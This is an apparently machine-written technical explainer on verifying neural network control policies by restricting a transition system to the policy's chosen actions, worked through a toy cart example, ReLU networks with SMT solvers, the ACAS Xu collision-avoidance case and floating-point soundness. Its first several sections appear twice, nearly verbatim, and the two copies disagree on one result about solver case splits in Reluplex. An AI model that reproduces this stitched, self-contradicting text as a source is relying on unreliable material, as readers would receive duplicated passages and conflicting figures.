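# Verifying the safety of neural policies by restricting the transition system to the policy's actions

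## What is checked: a policy, a transition system and a set of unsafe states

A neural policy is a neural network that controls a system, such as an aircraft, a robot or a queue of jobs, step by step. At each step, it takes the system's current state as input and outputs an action. Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and reward, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up computing. Tests only show how the network behaved in the situations that somebody tried, while formal verification aims at a proof that covers every situation a mathematical model of the system allows.

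One method starts from a model that contains every step any controller could cause. The verifier deletes the steps that the policy would not take, then searches the remaining steps for a route from a start state to an unsafe state. If there is no such route, the policy is safe in the model. Showing that it is also safe on the real machine requires a separate argument about how the model relates to the machine.

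### States, actions and steps

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, give definitions suited to the kind of finite models common in automated planning. A state assigns a value to every variable, and each variable ranges over a bounded interval of integers. A model with ten variables, each with seven possible values, has more than 282 million states.

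Actions appear in the model as labels, such as "go" or "back". One or more operators define what each action does. An operator is a triple (g, l, u), where the guard g is a condition the current state must satisfy for the operator to apply, the label l names the action, and the update u computes the new values of the variables. Guards and updates are linear, so they may add variables and multiply them by constants, but they may not multiply one variable by another.

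The transition system consists of the states, the labels and the steps. A triple (s, l, s′) is a step exactly when some operator with label l has a guard that holds in s and an update that turns s into s′. Several operators may share a label. If the guards of two of them hold in the same state, the action can have two outcomes there, and the model contains no information about which will occur or how likely each is. This nondeterminism lets a modeller represent uncertainty, such as whether a wheel will slip or a gripper will drop its block, but the proof must then cover every outcome. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, represent nondeterminism with a function that returns, for a state and an action, the set of states that may come next.

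Take a cart on a short track. Its only variable is its position x, a whole number from 0 to 6. It starts at 0, and positions 5 and 6 are unsafe, say because the rails there are broken. "Go" moves the cart 1 or 2 positions forward. "Back" moves it 1 position back or leaves it where it is. Four operators describe this:

- "go", if x ≤ 5: x becomes x + 1
- "go", if x ≤ 4: x becomes x + 2
- "back", if x ≥ 1: x becomes x − 1
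- "back", in every state: x stays as it is

The guards keep the cart on the track. At position 5 "go" therefore has only one outcome, and at position 6 it has none.

A safety property is a pair (φ₀, φ_U) of a start condition and an unsafe condition. For the cart these are x = 0 and x ≥ 5. A state is reachable if some chain of steps, possibly of length zero, leads to it from a state that meets the start condition. The system violates the property, and so is unsafe, if at least one reachable state meets the unsafe condition. The cart's full system is unsafe because three steps take it from 0 to 6: "go" from 0 to 2, from 2 to 4, and from 4 to 6. This is normal and does not imply a fault in any controller, since there would be little need to check a system in which no sequence of actions could do harm.

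The word "unsafe" has a second meaning in this literature. Schmalz and Jain call positions like 5 and 6 fail states, and they call a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee avoiding the fail states from there on. For the cart the two sets are the same, because "back" never moves it forward from 3 or 4. If "back" could slide the cart from 4 to 5, position 4 would be unsafe in their sense without being forbidden itself. A safety property needs only the narrower meaning, the states that φ_U describes.

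### The policy and the restricted system

A policy π is a function from states to labels. A neural network that represents π has one input for each state variable and one output for each action, and the policy picks the action with the largest output. The choice is deterministic and has no memory, so the same state always gets the same action. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, distinguish such stateless policies from stateful ones, which are usually recurrent networks. Stateful policies do not fit the definition above because their choice also depends on earlier observations.

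The restricted system has the same states and labels as the full one, but it keeps only the steps whose label the policy picks:

T^π = {(s, l, s′) ∈ T | π(s) = l}

where T is the set of all steps. The restriction removes the alternatives among actions and leaves the nondeterminism alone, so every outcome of the chosen action stays in. A policy is safe with respect to (φ₀, φ_U) if and only if the restricted system is.

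Suppose that the cart's policy picks "go" at positions 0 to 2 and "back" everywhere else.

| Position | "Go" leads to | "Back" leads to | Policy picks | Steps kept lead to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 2 | 0 | go | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | go | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | go | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | back | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | back | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4, 5 | back | 4, 5 |
| 6 | none | 5, 6 | back | 5, 6 |

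The full system has 24 steps and the restricted one has 14. Starting from 0, the search finds 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. From 3 and 4 the cart can only stay or move back, so the search ends with the positions 0 to 4. None of these is unsafe, so the policy is safe. This holds for runs of any length, even if the cart moves between 2, 3 and 4 forever, because every step from one of the positions 0 to 4 ends in one of them.

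The restricted system still contains positions 5 and 6 and their transitions, but the cart never reaches them from 0. If the start condition were x ≤ 5, the same policy would be unsafe. *VESPA* (2026), which treats decision-tree policies, states that the reachable set depends on the start states, the environment's transition function and the policy. Retraining the network, revising the operators or widening the start condition therefore creates a new verification problem.

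A policy described as verified may have been checked for only a fixed number of steps, because many methods look no further ahead. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on neural controllers of continuous systems, for example, defines safety as every run avoiding the unsafe states at each step up to a horizon T. A cart that picks "go" wherever it can passes such a check for T = 2, since two steps bring it to position 4 at most, but the third step takes it onto the broken rails. A safety property also doesn't require progress. A policy that picks "back" everywhere is safe, though it leaves the cart at 0. In *Closing the Loop*, a separate condition requires every run to reach a goal set.

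### ReLU networks and SMT solvers

One can run the network on each of seven positions and write the answers in a table, but with hundreds of millions of states the verifier has to analyse the network itself. The network usually uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes each node in a hidden layer as taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adding a constant to get z, and applying ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The node outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and it is linear in each of these two cases.

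The cart's policy has one hidden node, h = ReLU(x − 2). The output for "go" is fixed at 0.5, the output for "back" equals h, and the policy chooses the action with the larger output. At positions 0, 1 and 2, h is 0, so the policy chooses "go". From position 3 on, h is at least 1, so it chooses "back".

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution, and returns one if it exists. The constraints may combine logic with arithmetic. Verifiers use constraints that describe a violation, so any solution is a concrete counterexample, and if there is no solution, no violation exists. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver built for neural networks, which splits a ReLU into its two cases when necessary.

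For the cart one can ask whether "go" ever leads out of the positions 0 to 4. The two-position outcome gives the constraints

0 ≤ x ≤ 4, h = max(0, x − 2), 0.5 > h, x′ = x + 2, x′ ≥ 5.

The last two force x to be at least 3, so h is at least 1, which contradicts 0.5 > h, and there is no solution. The one-position outcome has no solution for the same reason, and "back" never increases x. Since the cart starts inside the set, this proves the policy safe without listing the states. Vinzent and colleagues use a technique called predicate abstraction to run similar solver queries about whole groups of states.

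Verification can be slow because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases to split into. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all inputs. But the worst case need not occur. On networks with 300 ReLUs, the average nesting depth of their solver's splits never exceeded 69 for the properties it settled, because bounds on the remaining nodes often determined their cases without a split.

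### Single decisions and whole runs

A solver query about one network evaluation establishes much less than a proof about a run. Published results often mix the two, so readers should check which one a result provides. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls them step-wise and multi-step verification, respectively.

Step-wise verification takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and asks whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. The survey's example is a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains all sensor readings close to that situation, and the network must not give the forward action the highest score on any of them. The environment does not come into it. (The direction of Y is easy to get wrong. The survey defines Y as the unsafe outputs, but the formula in its example describes the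 safe ones, with left or right scoring above forward. Encoded as it stands, the query would report a violation for a network that behaves correctly.)

Multi-step verification uses the restricted system to check whether any run of the policy and environment together, from a given set of start states, ever enters an unsafe state. For the cart, the result can differ from that of a step-wise check in both directions. One step-wise rule is that the network must not pick "go" at position 4, right next to the broken rails. A policy that picks "go" at 0 to 3 and "back" at 4 obeys this rule, but the cart can still jump from 3 to 5, onto the broken rails. A stricter rule is that the network must not pick "go" from position 3 upwards. A policy that breaks this rule only at position 5 is still safe, because the cart never gets there.

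One step-wise rule, no "go" at 3 or 4, does settle the matter. But choosing that rule requires first working out from the operators that "go" from 3 may end at 5, and that no step the rule permits leaves positions 0 to 4. Choosing the rule therefore already involves reasoning about runs. This takes a minute for a cart, but for a system with realistic dynamics it seems to me to be most of the work.

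## What is checked: a policy, a transition system and a set of unsafe states

A neural policy is a neural network that controls a system, such as an aircraft, a robot or a queue of jobs. At each step, it takes in the system's current state and outputs an action, which is followed by a new state. Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), and nobody writes down the rule it computes. Testing covers only the situations that somebody tried, whereas formal verification aims for a proof about every situation that a mathematical model of the system allows.

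One method starts from a model that contains every step any controller could cause. The verifier deletes the steps that the policy would not take, then searches the remaining steps for a route from a start state to an unsafe state. If there is no such route, the policy is safe in the model. Showing that it is also safe on the real machine requires a separate argument about how the model relates to the machine.

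### States, actions and steps

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, give definitions suited to the finite models common in automated planning. A state assigns each variable of the model an integer from its own bounded interval. A model with ten variables of seven values each has more than 282 million states.

The model represents actions as labels, such as "go" or "back". One or more operators define what each action does. An operator is a triple (g, l, u). The guard g is a condition that must hold in the current state for the operator to apply, the label l names the action, and the update u computes the new values of the variables. Guards and updates are linear, so they can add variables and multiply them by constants but cannot multiply one variable by another.

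The transition system consists of states, labels and steps. A triple (s, l, s′) is a step exactly when some operator with label l has a guard that holds in s and an update that turns s into s′. Several operators may share a label. If the guards of two of them hold in the same state, the action can have two outcomes there, and the model does not specify which will occur or how likely each is. This nondeterminism lets a modeller include outcomes that they cannot predict, such as a wheel slipping or a gripper dropping its block, but the proof must then cover every outcome. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) expresses nondeterminism as a function that takes a state and an action and returns the set of possible next states.

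Take a cart on a short track. Its only variable is its position x, a whole number from 0 to 6. It starts at 0, and positions 5 and 6 are unsafe, say because the rails there are broken. "Go" moves the cart 1 or 2 positions forward. "Back" moves it 1 position back or leaves it where it is. Four operators describe this:

- "go", if x ≤ 5: x becomes x + 1
- "go", if x ≤ 4: x becomes x + 2
- "back", if x ≥ 1: x becomes x − 1
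- "back", in every state: x stays as it is

The guards keep the cart on the track. At position 5 "go" therefore has only one outcome, and at position 6 it has none.

A safety property is a pair (φ₀, φ_U) of a start condition and an unsafe condition. For the cart these are x = 0 and x ≥ 5. A state is reachable if some chain of steps, possibly of length zero, leads to it from a state that meets the start condition. A system is unsafe, meaning that it violates the property, if any reachable state meets the unsafe condition. The cart's full system is unsafe because three "go" steps take the cart from 0 to 2, then to 4, then to 6. This is normal, since there would be little need to check a system in which no sequence of actions could do harm, and it does not imply that any particular controller is unsafe.

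The word "unsafe" has a second meaning in this literature. Schmalz and Jain call positions like 5 and 6 fail states, and they call a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee avoiding the fail states from there on. For the cart, the two sets are the same because "back" never carries it forward from 3 or 4. If "back" could slide the cart from 4 to 5, position 4 would be unsafe in their sense without being forbidden. Defining a safety property requires only the narrower meaning, the states that φ_U describes.

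### The policy and the restricted system

A policy π is a function from states to action labels. When a neural network represents it, the network has one input for each state variable and one output for each action, and the policy picks the action with the largest output. The policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it always picks the same action in the same state. Policies that use recurrent networks do not fit this definition because their choice also depends on earlier observations. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) calls these policies stateful and those without memory stateless.

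The restricted system has the same states and labels as the full one, but it keeps only the steps whose label the policy picks:

T^π = {(s, l, s′) ∈ T | π(s) = l}

where T is the set of all steps. The restriction removes the alternatives among actions and leaves the nondeterminism alone, so every outcome of the chosen action stays in. A policy is safe with respect to (φ₀, φ_U) if and only if the restricted system is.

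Suppose that the cart's policy picks "go" at positions 0 to 2 and "back" everywhere else.

| Position | "Go" leads to | "Back" leads to | Policy picks | Steps kept lead to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 2 | 0 | go | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | go | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | go | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | back | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | back | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4, 5 | back | 4, 5 |
| 6 | none | 5, 6 | back | 5, 6 |

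The full system has 24 steps and the restricted one has 14. Starting from 0, the search finds positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. From 3 and 4 the cart can only stay or fall back, so the search ends with positions 0 to 4. None of these is unsafe, so the policy is safe. This holds for runs of any length, even if the cart moves between 2, 3 and 4 forever, because every step from positions 0 to 4 leads to a position in the same range.

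The restricted system still contains positions 5 and 6 and their steps, but the cart never reaches them from 0. With a start condition of x ≤ 5, the same policy would be unsafe. *VESPA* (2026), which deals with decision-tree policies, states that the reachable set depends on the start states, the environment's transition function and the policy. Retraining the network, revising the operators or widening the start condition therefore creates a new verification problem.

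Some methods check only a fixed number of steps. For neural controllers of continuous systems, *Closing the Loop* (2026) requires every run to avoid the unsafe states at each step up to a horizon T. A cart that picks "go" wherever it can passes such a check for T = 2, because two steps bring it to position 4 at most, but the third step takes it onto the broken rails. A safety property also doesn't require progress. A policy that picks "back" everywhere leaves the cart at 0 and is safe. *Closing the Loop* has a separate condition that requires all runs to reach a goal set.

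### ReLU networks and SMT solvers

One can run the network on each of seven positions and write the answers in a table, but with hundreds of millions of states the verifier has to reason about the network itself. Much of the work on this concerns networks with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how each node in a hidden layer computes z, a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer plus a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The node outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and it is linear in each case.

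The cart's policy has one hidden node, h = ReLU(x − 2). The output for "go" is fixed at 0.5, and the output for "back" equals h. At positions 0, 1 and 2, h is 0, so "go" has the higher output and the policy selects it. From position 3 on, h is at least 1, so the policy selects "back".

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution, and returns one if it does. The constraints may combine logic with arithmetic. In verification, they describe a violation, so a solution is a concrete counterexample, and "no solution" means that no violation exists. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver for neural networks that splits a ReLU into its two cases when necessary.

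For the cart one can ask whether "go" ever leads out of the positions 0 to 4. The two-position outcome gives the constraints

0 ≤ x ≤ 4, h = max(0, x − 2), 0.5 > h, x′ = x + 2, x′ ≥ 5.

The last two conditions require x to be at least 3, so h is at least 1. This contradicts 0.5 > h, so there is no solution. The one-position outcome has no solution for the same reason, and "back" never increases x. Since the cart starts inside the set, this proves the policy safe without listing the states. Vinzent and colleagues use a technique called predicate abstraction to give a solver similar queries about whole groups of states.

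Case splits can make verification slow, because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all inputs. On networks with 300 ReLUs, however, their solver often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the bounds it had derived determined the cases for the rest.

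### Single decisions and whole runs

A solver query about one network evaluation establishes much less than a proof about a run, so readers of a published result should check which one it reports. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call these step-wise and multi-step verification.

Step-wise verification takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and asks whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. The survey's example is a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains all sensor readings close to that situation, and the network must not give the forward action the highest score on any of them. The environment does not come into it. (The direction of Y is easy to get wrong. The survey defines Y as the unsafe outputs, but the formula in its example describes the safe ones, with left or right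 scoring above forward. Taken literally, the query would report a violation for a network that behaves correctly.)

Multi-step verification uses the restricted system to check whether any run of the policy and environment together, from a given set of start states, ever enters an unsafe state. For the cart, step-wise and multi-step checks can disagree in both directions. Suppose a step-wise rule forbids the network from picking "go" at position 4, right next to the broken rails. A policy that picks "go" at positions 0 to 3 and "back" at 4 obeys the rule, but the cart can still jump from 3 to 5. If a stricter rule forbids "go" at every position from 3 upwards, a policy that breaks it only at position 5 is still safe, because the cart never gets there.

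A step-wise rule that forbids "go" at 3 and 4 does settle the matter. But choosing that rule requires reasoning about runs, because someone must first work out from the operators that "go" from 3 may end at 5, and that no other permitted step leaves positions 0 to 4. This takes a minute for a cart, but it is likely to be most of the work with realistic dynamics.

Tools for step-wise verification are more mature than those for multi-step verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* on a yearly contest in which eight teams ran their verifiers on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues find no standardized benchmarks for multi-step verification and name scalability as the main obstacle.

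The gap has shown up in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype replaced its lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small ReLU networks, which advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also tested whether "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. 35 networks broke this rule, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. These results do not establish whether aircraft would collide.

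Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up that question under assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. In the start states, the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the unsafe states, they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no time left until vertical separation is lost. Bak and Tran rounded the states to a grid, searched backwards from the unsafe states, and replayed the routes they found on the original system, without rounding. The replays produced near collisions, usually within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

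Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for verification because unsafe runs were rare. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found an average of about 17 unsafe runs per batch when both aircraft flew at the same altitude. When the vertical separation shrank during the encounter, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches contained none.

The system with rounded states is provably safe over a narrower range of conditions, in which the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes to compute. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original networks again allowed a near collision.

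## When a proof about the restricted system holds for the deployed policy

A search through the restricted system checks whether the policy is safe in the model, but the purpose is to find out whether the network is safe when it runs on a machine. The restricted system captures the policy's behaviour in the model exactly, so both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are correct there. Only a "safe" verdict carries over to the machine, and only under conditions that are easy to break without noticing.

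### Runs of the policy and paths of the restricted system

A run of a policy π is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … whose first state meets the start condition φ₀. In each state sᵢ, the policy picks the action π(sᵢ), and the system follows some step (sᵢ, π(sᵢ), sᵢ₊₁) from the set T of all steps. A path of the restricted system also starts in a state that meets φ₀, but it follows steps from T^π.

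The runs of π are exactly the paths of T^π. Every step of a run has the form (s, π(s), s′), and T^π contains all steps of T that have this form, so every run is a path. Conversely, T^π contains a step (s, l, s′) only if l = π(s), so every path is a run. An unsafe state therefore lies on some run exactly when it lies on some path, which means that the policy is safe if and only if the restricted system is.

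Vinzent and colleagues adopt this equivalence as their definition of a safe policy. The proof is still useful because it shows that the definition assumes the state alone determines the action. If a controller could pick "go" at position 3 on one visit and "back" on the next, no set of the form T^π would match its runs.

If the policy picks an action that has no step in the current state, the run ends early, and the path in the restricted system ends there too. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extends the method to controllers that choose only among the applicable actions. Such a controller computes a different function π, so its restricted system is also different.

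### From the model to the machine

Suppose that every situation the machine can be in has a description, which is the model state that matches it. A cart standing 2.1 metres along the track might have the description x = 2. A safety proof carries over to the machine if three conditions hold:

- Every real run begins in a situation whose description meets φ₀.
- Whenever the current description s is reachable in the restricted system and the machine moves on to a situation with description s′, the step (s, π(s), s′) is in T.
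- Whenever the machine does harm during a step, the description at the end of that step meets the unsafe condition φ_U.

Every description along a real run is then reachable in the restricted system, by induction. The initial description is reachable because it meets φ₀. If the description s after some number of steps is reachable, so is the next one, because T contains the step the machine takes from s, and that step is labelled π(s), so T^π contains it too. If the restricted system is safe, no reachable description meets φ_U, so the machine never does harm.

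The induction never uses a step from an unreachable state, so the proof holds even if the model is wrong about those steps. In the cart's model, "back" at position 5 moves the cart to 4 or leaves it at 5, but on real broken rails the cart might tip over. This error doesn't affect the proof, because the cart never reaches 5 under the verified policy. Another policy might reach states where the model is wrong, so if the model was checked only on one policy's reachable states, that check has to be extended when the policy changes.

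Instead of computing the reachable states exactly, the verifier can use any set that contains all the start states and no unsafe state, as long as no step of the restricted system leads out of it. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) calls such a set an inductive invariant. For the cart, positions 0 to 4 form one. It is enough for the model to be right on the invariant, which always includes the reachable states.

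The converse fails because T may contain steps that the machine never takes. Suppose a policy picks "go" at positions 0 to 3 and "back" from 4 on, and the real cart has a weak motor that advances it only 1 position at a time. The model contains an unsafe path from 0 to 1 to 3 to 5, but the real cart gets no further than 4.

Verifiers also use this one-way argument to simplify a model. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) considers systems whose equations of motion contain functions, such as sine, that solvers for ReLU networks cannot handle. It replaces each of these functions with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. The result is an over-approximation, so if it has no unsafe run, neither do the original equations. A model fitted to data does not justify this conclusion, because it may lack some of the original's behaviour. Even with sound bounds, the proof applies to the machine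 only if the original equations describe it well enough to satisfy the conditions above.

A model may also need steps that no action causes, such as a gust of wind pushing the cart. The system can take these steps whatever action the policy picks. Vinzent and colleagues call them silent steps in their technical report but leave them out of their main text. Applied literally to a model with wind, the main text's definition of T^π would delete every gust, including one that pushes the cart from 4 to 5. The restricted system must keep all silent steps.

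Harm between two steps is also easy to miss. In the Racetrack benchmark from the same report, a car must not crash into a wall, but the model checks for a collision only where a move ends. A car that passes through a wall and ends its move on free track therefore counts as safe. That is acceptable in a benchmark, but for a real vehicle the unsafe condition would have to cover the whole move.

### What a proof covers when steps are removed

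If one system's steps and start states are all included in another's, then every path of the smaller system is also a path of the larger one, so the smaller system can reach only states that the larger one can reach. Removing steps therefore preserves safety, and the more steps the verifier leaves in, the more controllers the proof covers.

A proof for the full system covers every controller, including those that have memory or act at random, because controllers can only take steps in T. The cart has no such proof because its full system is unsafe.

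The verifier can also choose a set of permitted actions A(s) for each state s and keep only the steps whose label is in A(s). For the cart, if "back" is permitted everywhere and "go" only at 0, 1 and 2, the search again finds positions 0 to 4, so this system is safe. The proof covers every policy that picks permitted actions at those five positions, whatever it picks at 5 and 6. With two actions and seven positions there are 128 policies, and the proof covers 32 of them. Some of the others are also safe. For example, a policy that picks "back" at 0 and "go" everywhere else never leaves 0.

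To show that a particular network qualifies, the step-wise query about "go" at 3 and 4 is enough.

A proof about T^π covers only π, from the given start states, and does not extend to a policy that merely resembles π. Zhu and colleagues take a trained network and search for a simple program that imitates it and can be proved safe. In one example, a pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 90 degrees. The program they found multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular velocity by −5.87, and applies the sum as its control action. They note that the proof for this program does not carry over to the network, which may behave in ways the program does not capture. They therefore let the network act in operation only while the next state stays inside the program's invariant.

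Removing start states also preserves safety, so a proof that fails for the full set of start states may still succeed for some of them. The search by Vinzent and colleagues therefore continues after reaching an unsafe state. On a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states safe. This proof for a narrower start condition is useful if the people who deploy the policy can rule out starting in the remaining 61 groups.

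### Start states, inputs and memory

Even with a perfect model of the track, a proof can fail to hold for the deployed policy. The cart may start in a state the proof does not cover, or the deployed controller may choose an action other than π(s).

An incomplete start condition is the simplest case. The policy that picks "back" at 0 and "go" everywhere else is safe when the cart starts at x = 0, but if someone parks the cart at 1, it can move to 3 and then to 5. Restarts also count as starts, so if the power fails and the cart resumes from where it stopped, the proof still holds because any state reachable from a reachable state is also reachable. The proof may not hold if a worker pushed the cart before it resumed.

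The state must also include every input to the policy. Suppose the cart's network has a second input d from a light sensor, with d = 0 by day and d = 2 in the dark, and the output for "back" is ReLU(x − 2 − d). By day the policy is unchanged. In the dark the output for "back" is 0 at every position up to 4, so the network picks "go" there and drives the cart onto the broken rails. A proof that leaves out d therefore covers only daytime operation. If d is made a state variable that may change at any step, the search finds the unsafe path. A network that takes only part of the state as input causes no such problem, because its choice is still a function of the state. But if the sensor reports the wrong position, the controller picks the action for a state the cart is not in.

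Memory breaks the proof in a similar way. Some controllers run the network only at every second step and repeat the previous action in between. The cart's usual network picks "go" at 0 to 2 and "back" from 3 on. With such a controller, the network picks "go" at 0, which moves the cart to 1, and the controller repeats "go", which moves it to 2. The network then picks "go" again, which moves the cart to 4, and the controller repeats "go", which moves it to 5 or 6. The restricted system built from the network alone has no "go" step at 4, so a search through it misses this run.

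To repair the proof, the verifier adds the memory to the state. A state becomes a pair (x, m), where m is the action to repeat, or "none" if it is the network's turn. The controller picks π(x) if m is "none" and m otherwise, which is a function of the pair, so the equivalence holds again. The new model has 21 states instead of 7, and it contains the unsafe path:

(0, none) → (1, go) → (2, none) → (4, go) → (6, none)

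The ACAS Xu networks, which tend to repeat their previous advice, need the same treatment. A recurrent network does too, in principle, but its memory is a vector of numbers, which makes the search much harder. Vinzent and colleagues cite work by Akintunde and others on verifying recurrent policies over runs of bounded length. To reduce computation, one can leave out the memory and permit, in each state, every action that some memory content could lead to. A proof is then still sound, but proof attempts will fail more often.

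Permitting every possible choice also works for a policy that picks actions at random, but it ignores how likely each choice is. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extend the method to probabilistic verification in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

### The same network and the same arithmetic

The proof must cover the exact network that is deployed and the code around it. Engineers often rescale a network's inputs. If the deployed code divides the cart's position by 6 but the proof omits this, the network's input never exceeds 1, so ReLU(x/6 − 2) is always 0 and the policy always picks "go". Compressing the weights before deployment also changes the function the network computes.

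A subtler problem is that proofs usually treat the network as a function on exact numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. Single precision, a common format, represents all whole numbers up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, but the next one, 16,777,217, is rounded to 16,777,216.

Rounding can invalidate the cart's proof. Suppose the hidden node becomes h = ReLU(x + 16,777,214) and the output for "back" becomes h − 16,777,216, while the output for "go" stays at 0.5. In exact arithmetic, the output for "back" is x − 2, so the policy is the same as before. In single precision, the sum at position 3 rounds from 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, so the output for "back" is 0 instead of 1. The controller then picks "go", and the cart can move from 3 to 5.

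Training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but rounding can also invalidate verdicts about trained networks. Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this on image classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They took images for which a verifier had proved robustness, meaning that no small change to the pixels changes the class, and dimmed each one until the proof only just succeeded. Then they searched nearby for an image that the running network classified differently. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of them on one fast GPU algorithm with larger rounding errors.

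*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier that proves robustness from a bound on how fast a classifier's outputs can change. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search refuted none of its certificates for ordinary test images on three normally trained classifiers. Murray then added a bias of one million to every node in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the altered cart network. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search now found a nearby image that the classifier assigned to a different class.

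The results differ because Jia and Rinard tuned their images to the limit of what the verifier could prove, while most of Murray's test images passed by a wide margin. Neither failure rate applies directly to policies. A policy proof often uses an exact solver, which leaves no safety margin, but its inputs may be a fixed grid of integers that no attacker can tune. For a network the deploying team trained itself, rounding is probably a small risk compared with errors in the environment model. This doesn't apply to a network from an untrusted supplier, who can choose the weights.

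The order of operations also matters. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together can affect the order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built classifiers with a hidden component that reacts to the order. On a GPU, one classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when processing ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when processing one at a time. They also prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network without being sound for the deployed one. If the order, precision and rounding are known and never vary, a verifier can follow them and avoid the problem.

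For policies that choose among a few actions, permitted actions offer another remedy. Let yₗ be the exact output for action l, and suppose that rounding changes each output by at most e. If the deployed controller picks l, then yₗ can be at most 2e below the highest exact output. The verifier therefore permits every action l with

yₗ ≥ yₖ − 2e for all other actions k.

A proof for these permitted actions holds for the deployed controller however the rounding turns out. In the cart's original network, the two outputs differ by at least 0.5 at every position, so its proof still holds for any e below 0.25. In the altered network, the error at position 3 is 1. Setting e = 1 permits "go" there, so the proof correctly fails.

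The bound e must come from a proof. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing it, because the actual error can be much larger on some networks. Murray derives error bounds for fully connected networks, after ruling out numbers too large for the format. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error.

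If few states are reachable, the verifier can run the deployed code on each of them, on the deployment hardware. In the experiments by Vinzent and colleagues, enumerating states took less than a second per policy on Racetrack but exceeded the 4-gigabyte memory limit on every other benchmark.

General software verifiers can also analyse the network's code with its floating-point operations, but they are not yet a dependable substitute. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight of them on 912 tasks. ESBMC, in its basic configuration, gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but it ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. PeSCo reported that the property held in ten cases where it did not.

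### Ties and retraining

The rule "pick the action with the largest output" is incomplete, because two outputs can be equal. The technical report by Vinzent and colleagues gives no rule for ties. Their solver encoding allows action l only if l's output is strictly greater than every other output. In a state where two actions tie for the highest output, the encoding allows neither, so it contains no step from that state. The deployed code still picks an action, often the tied action that comes first in its list.

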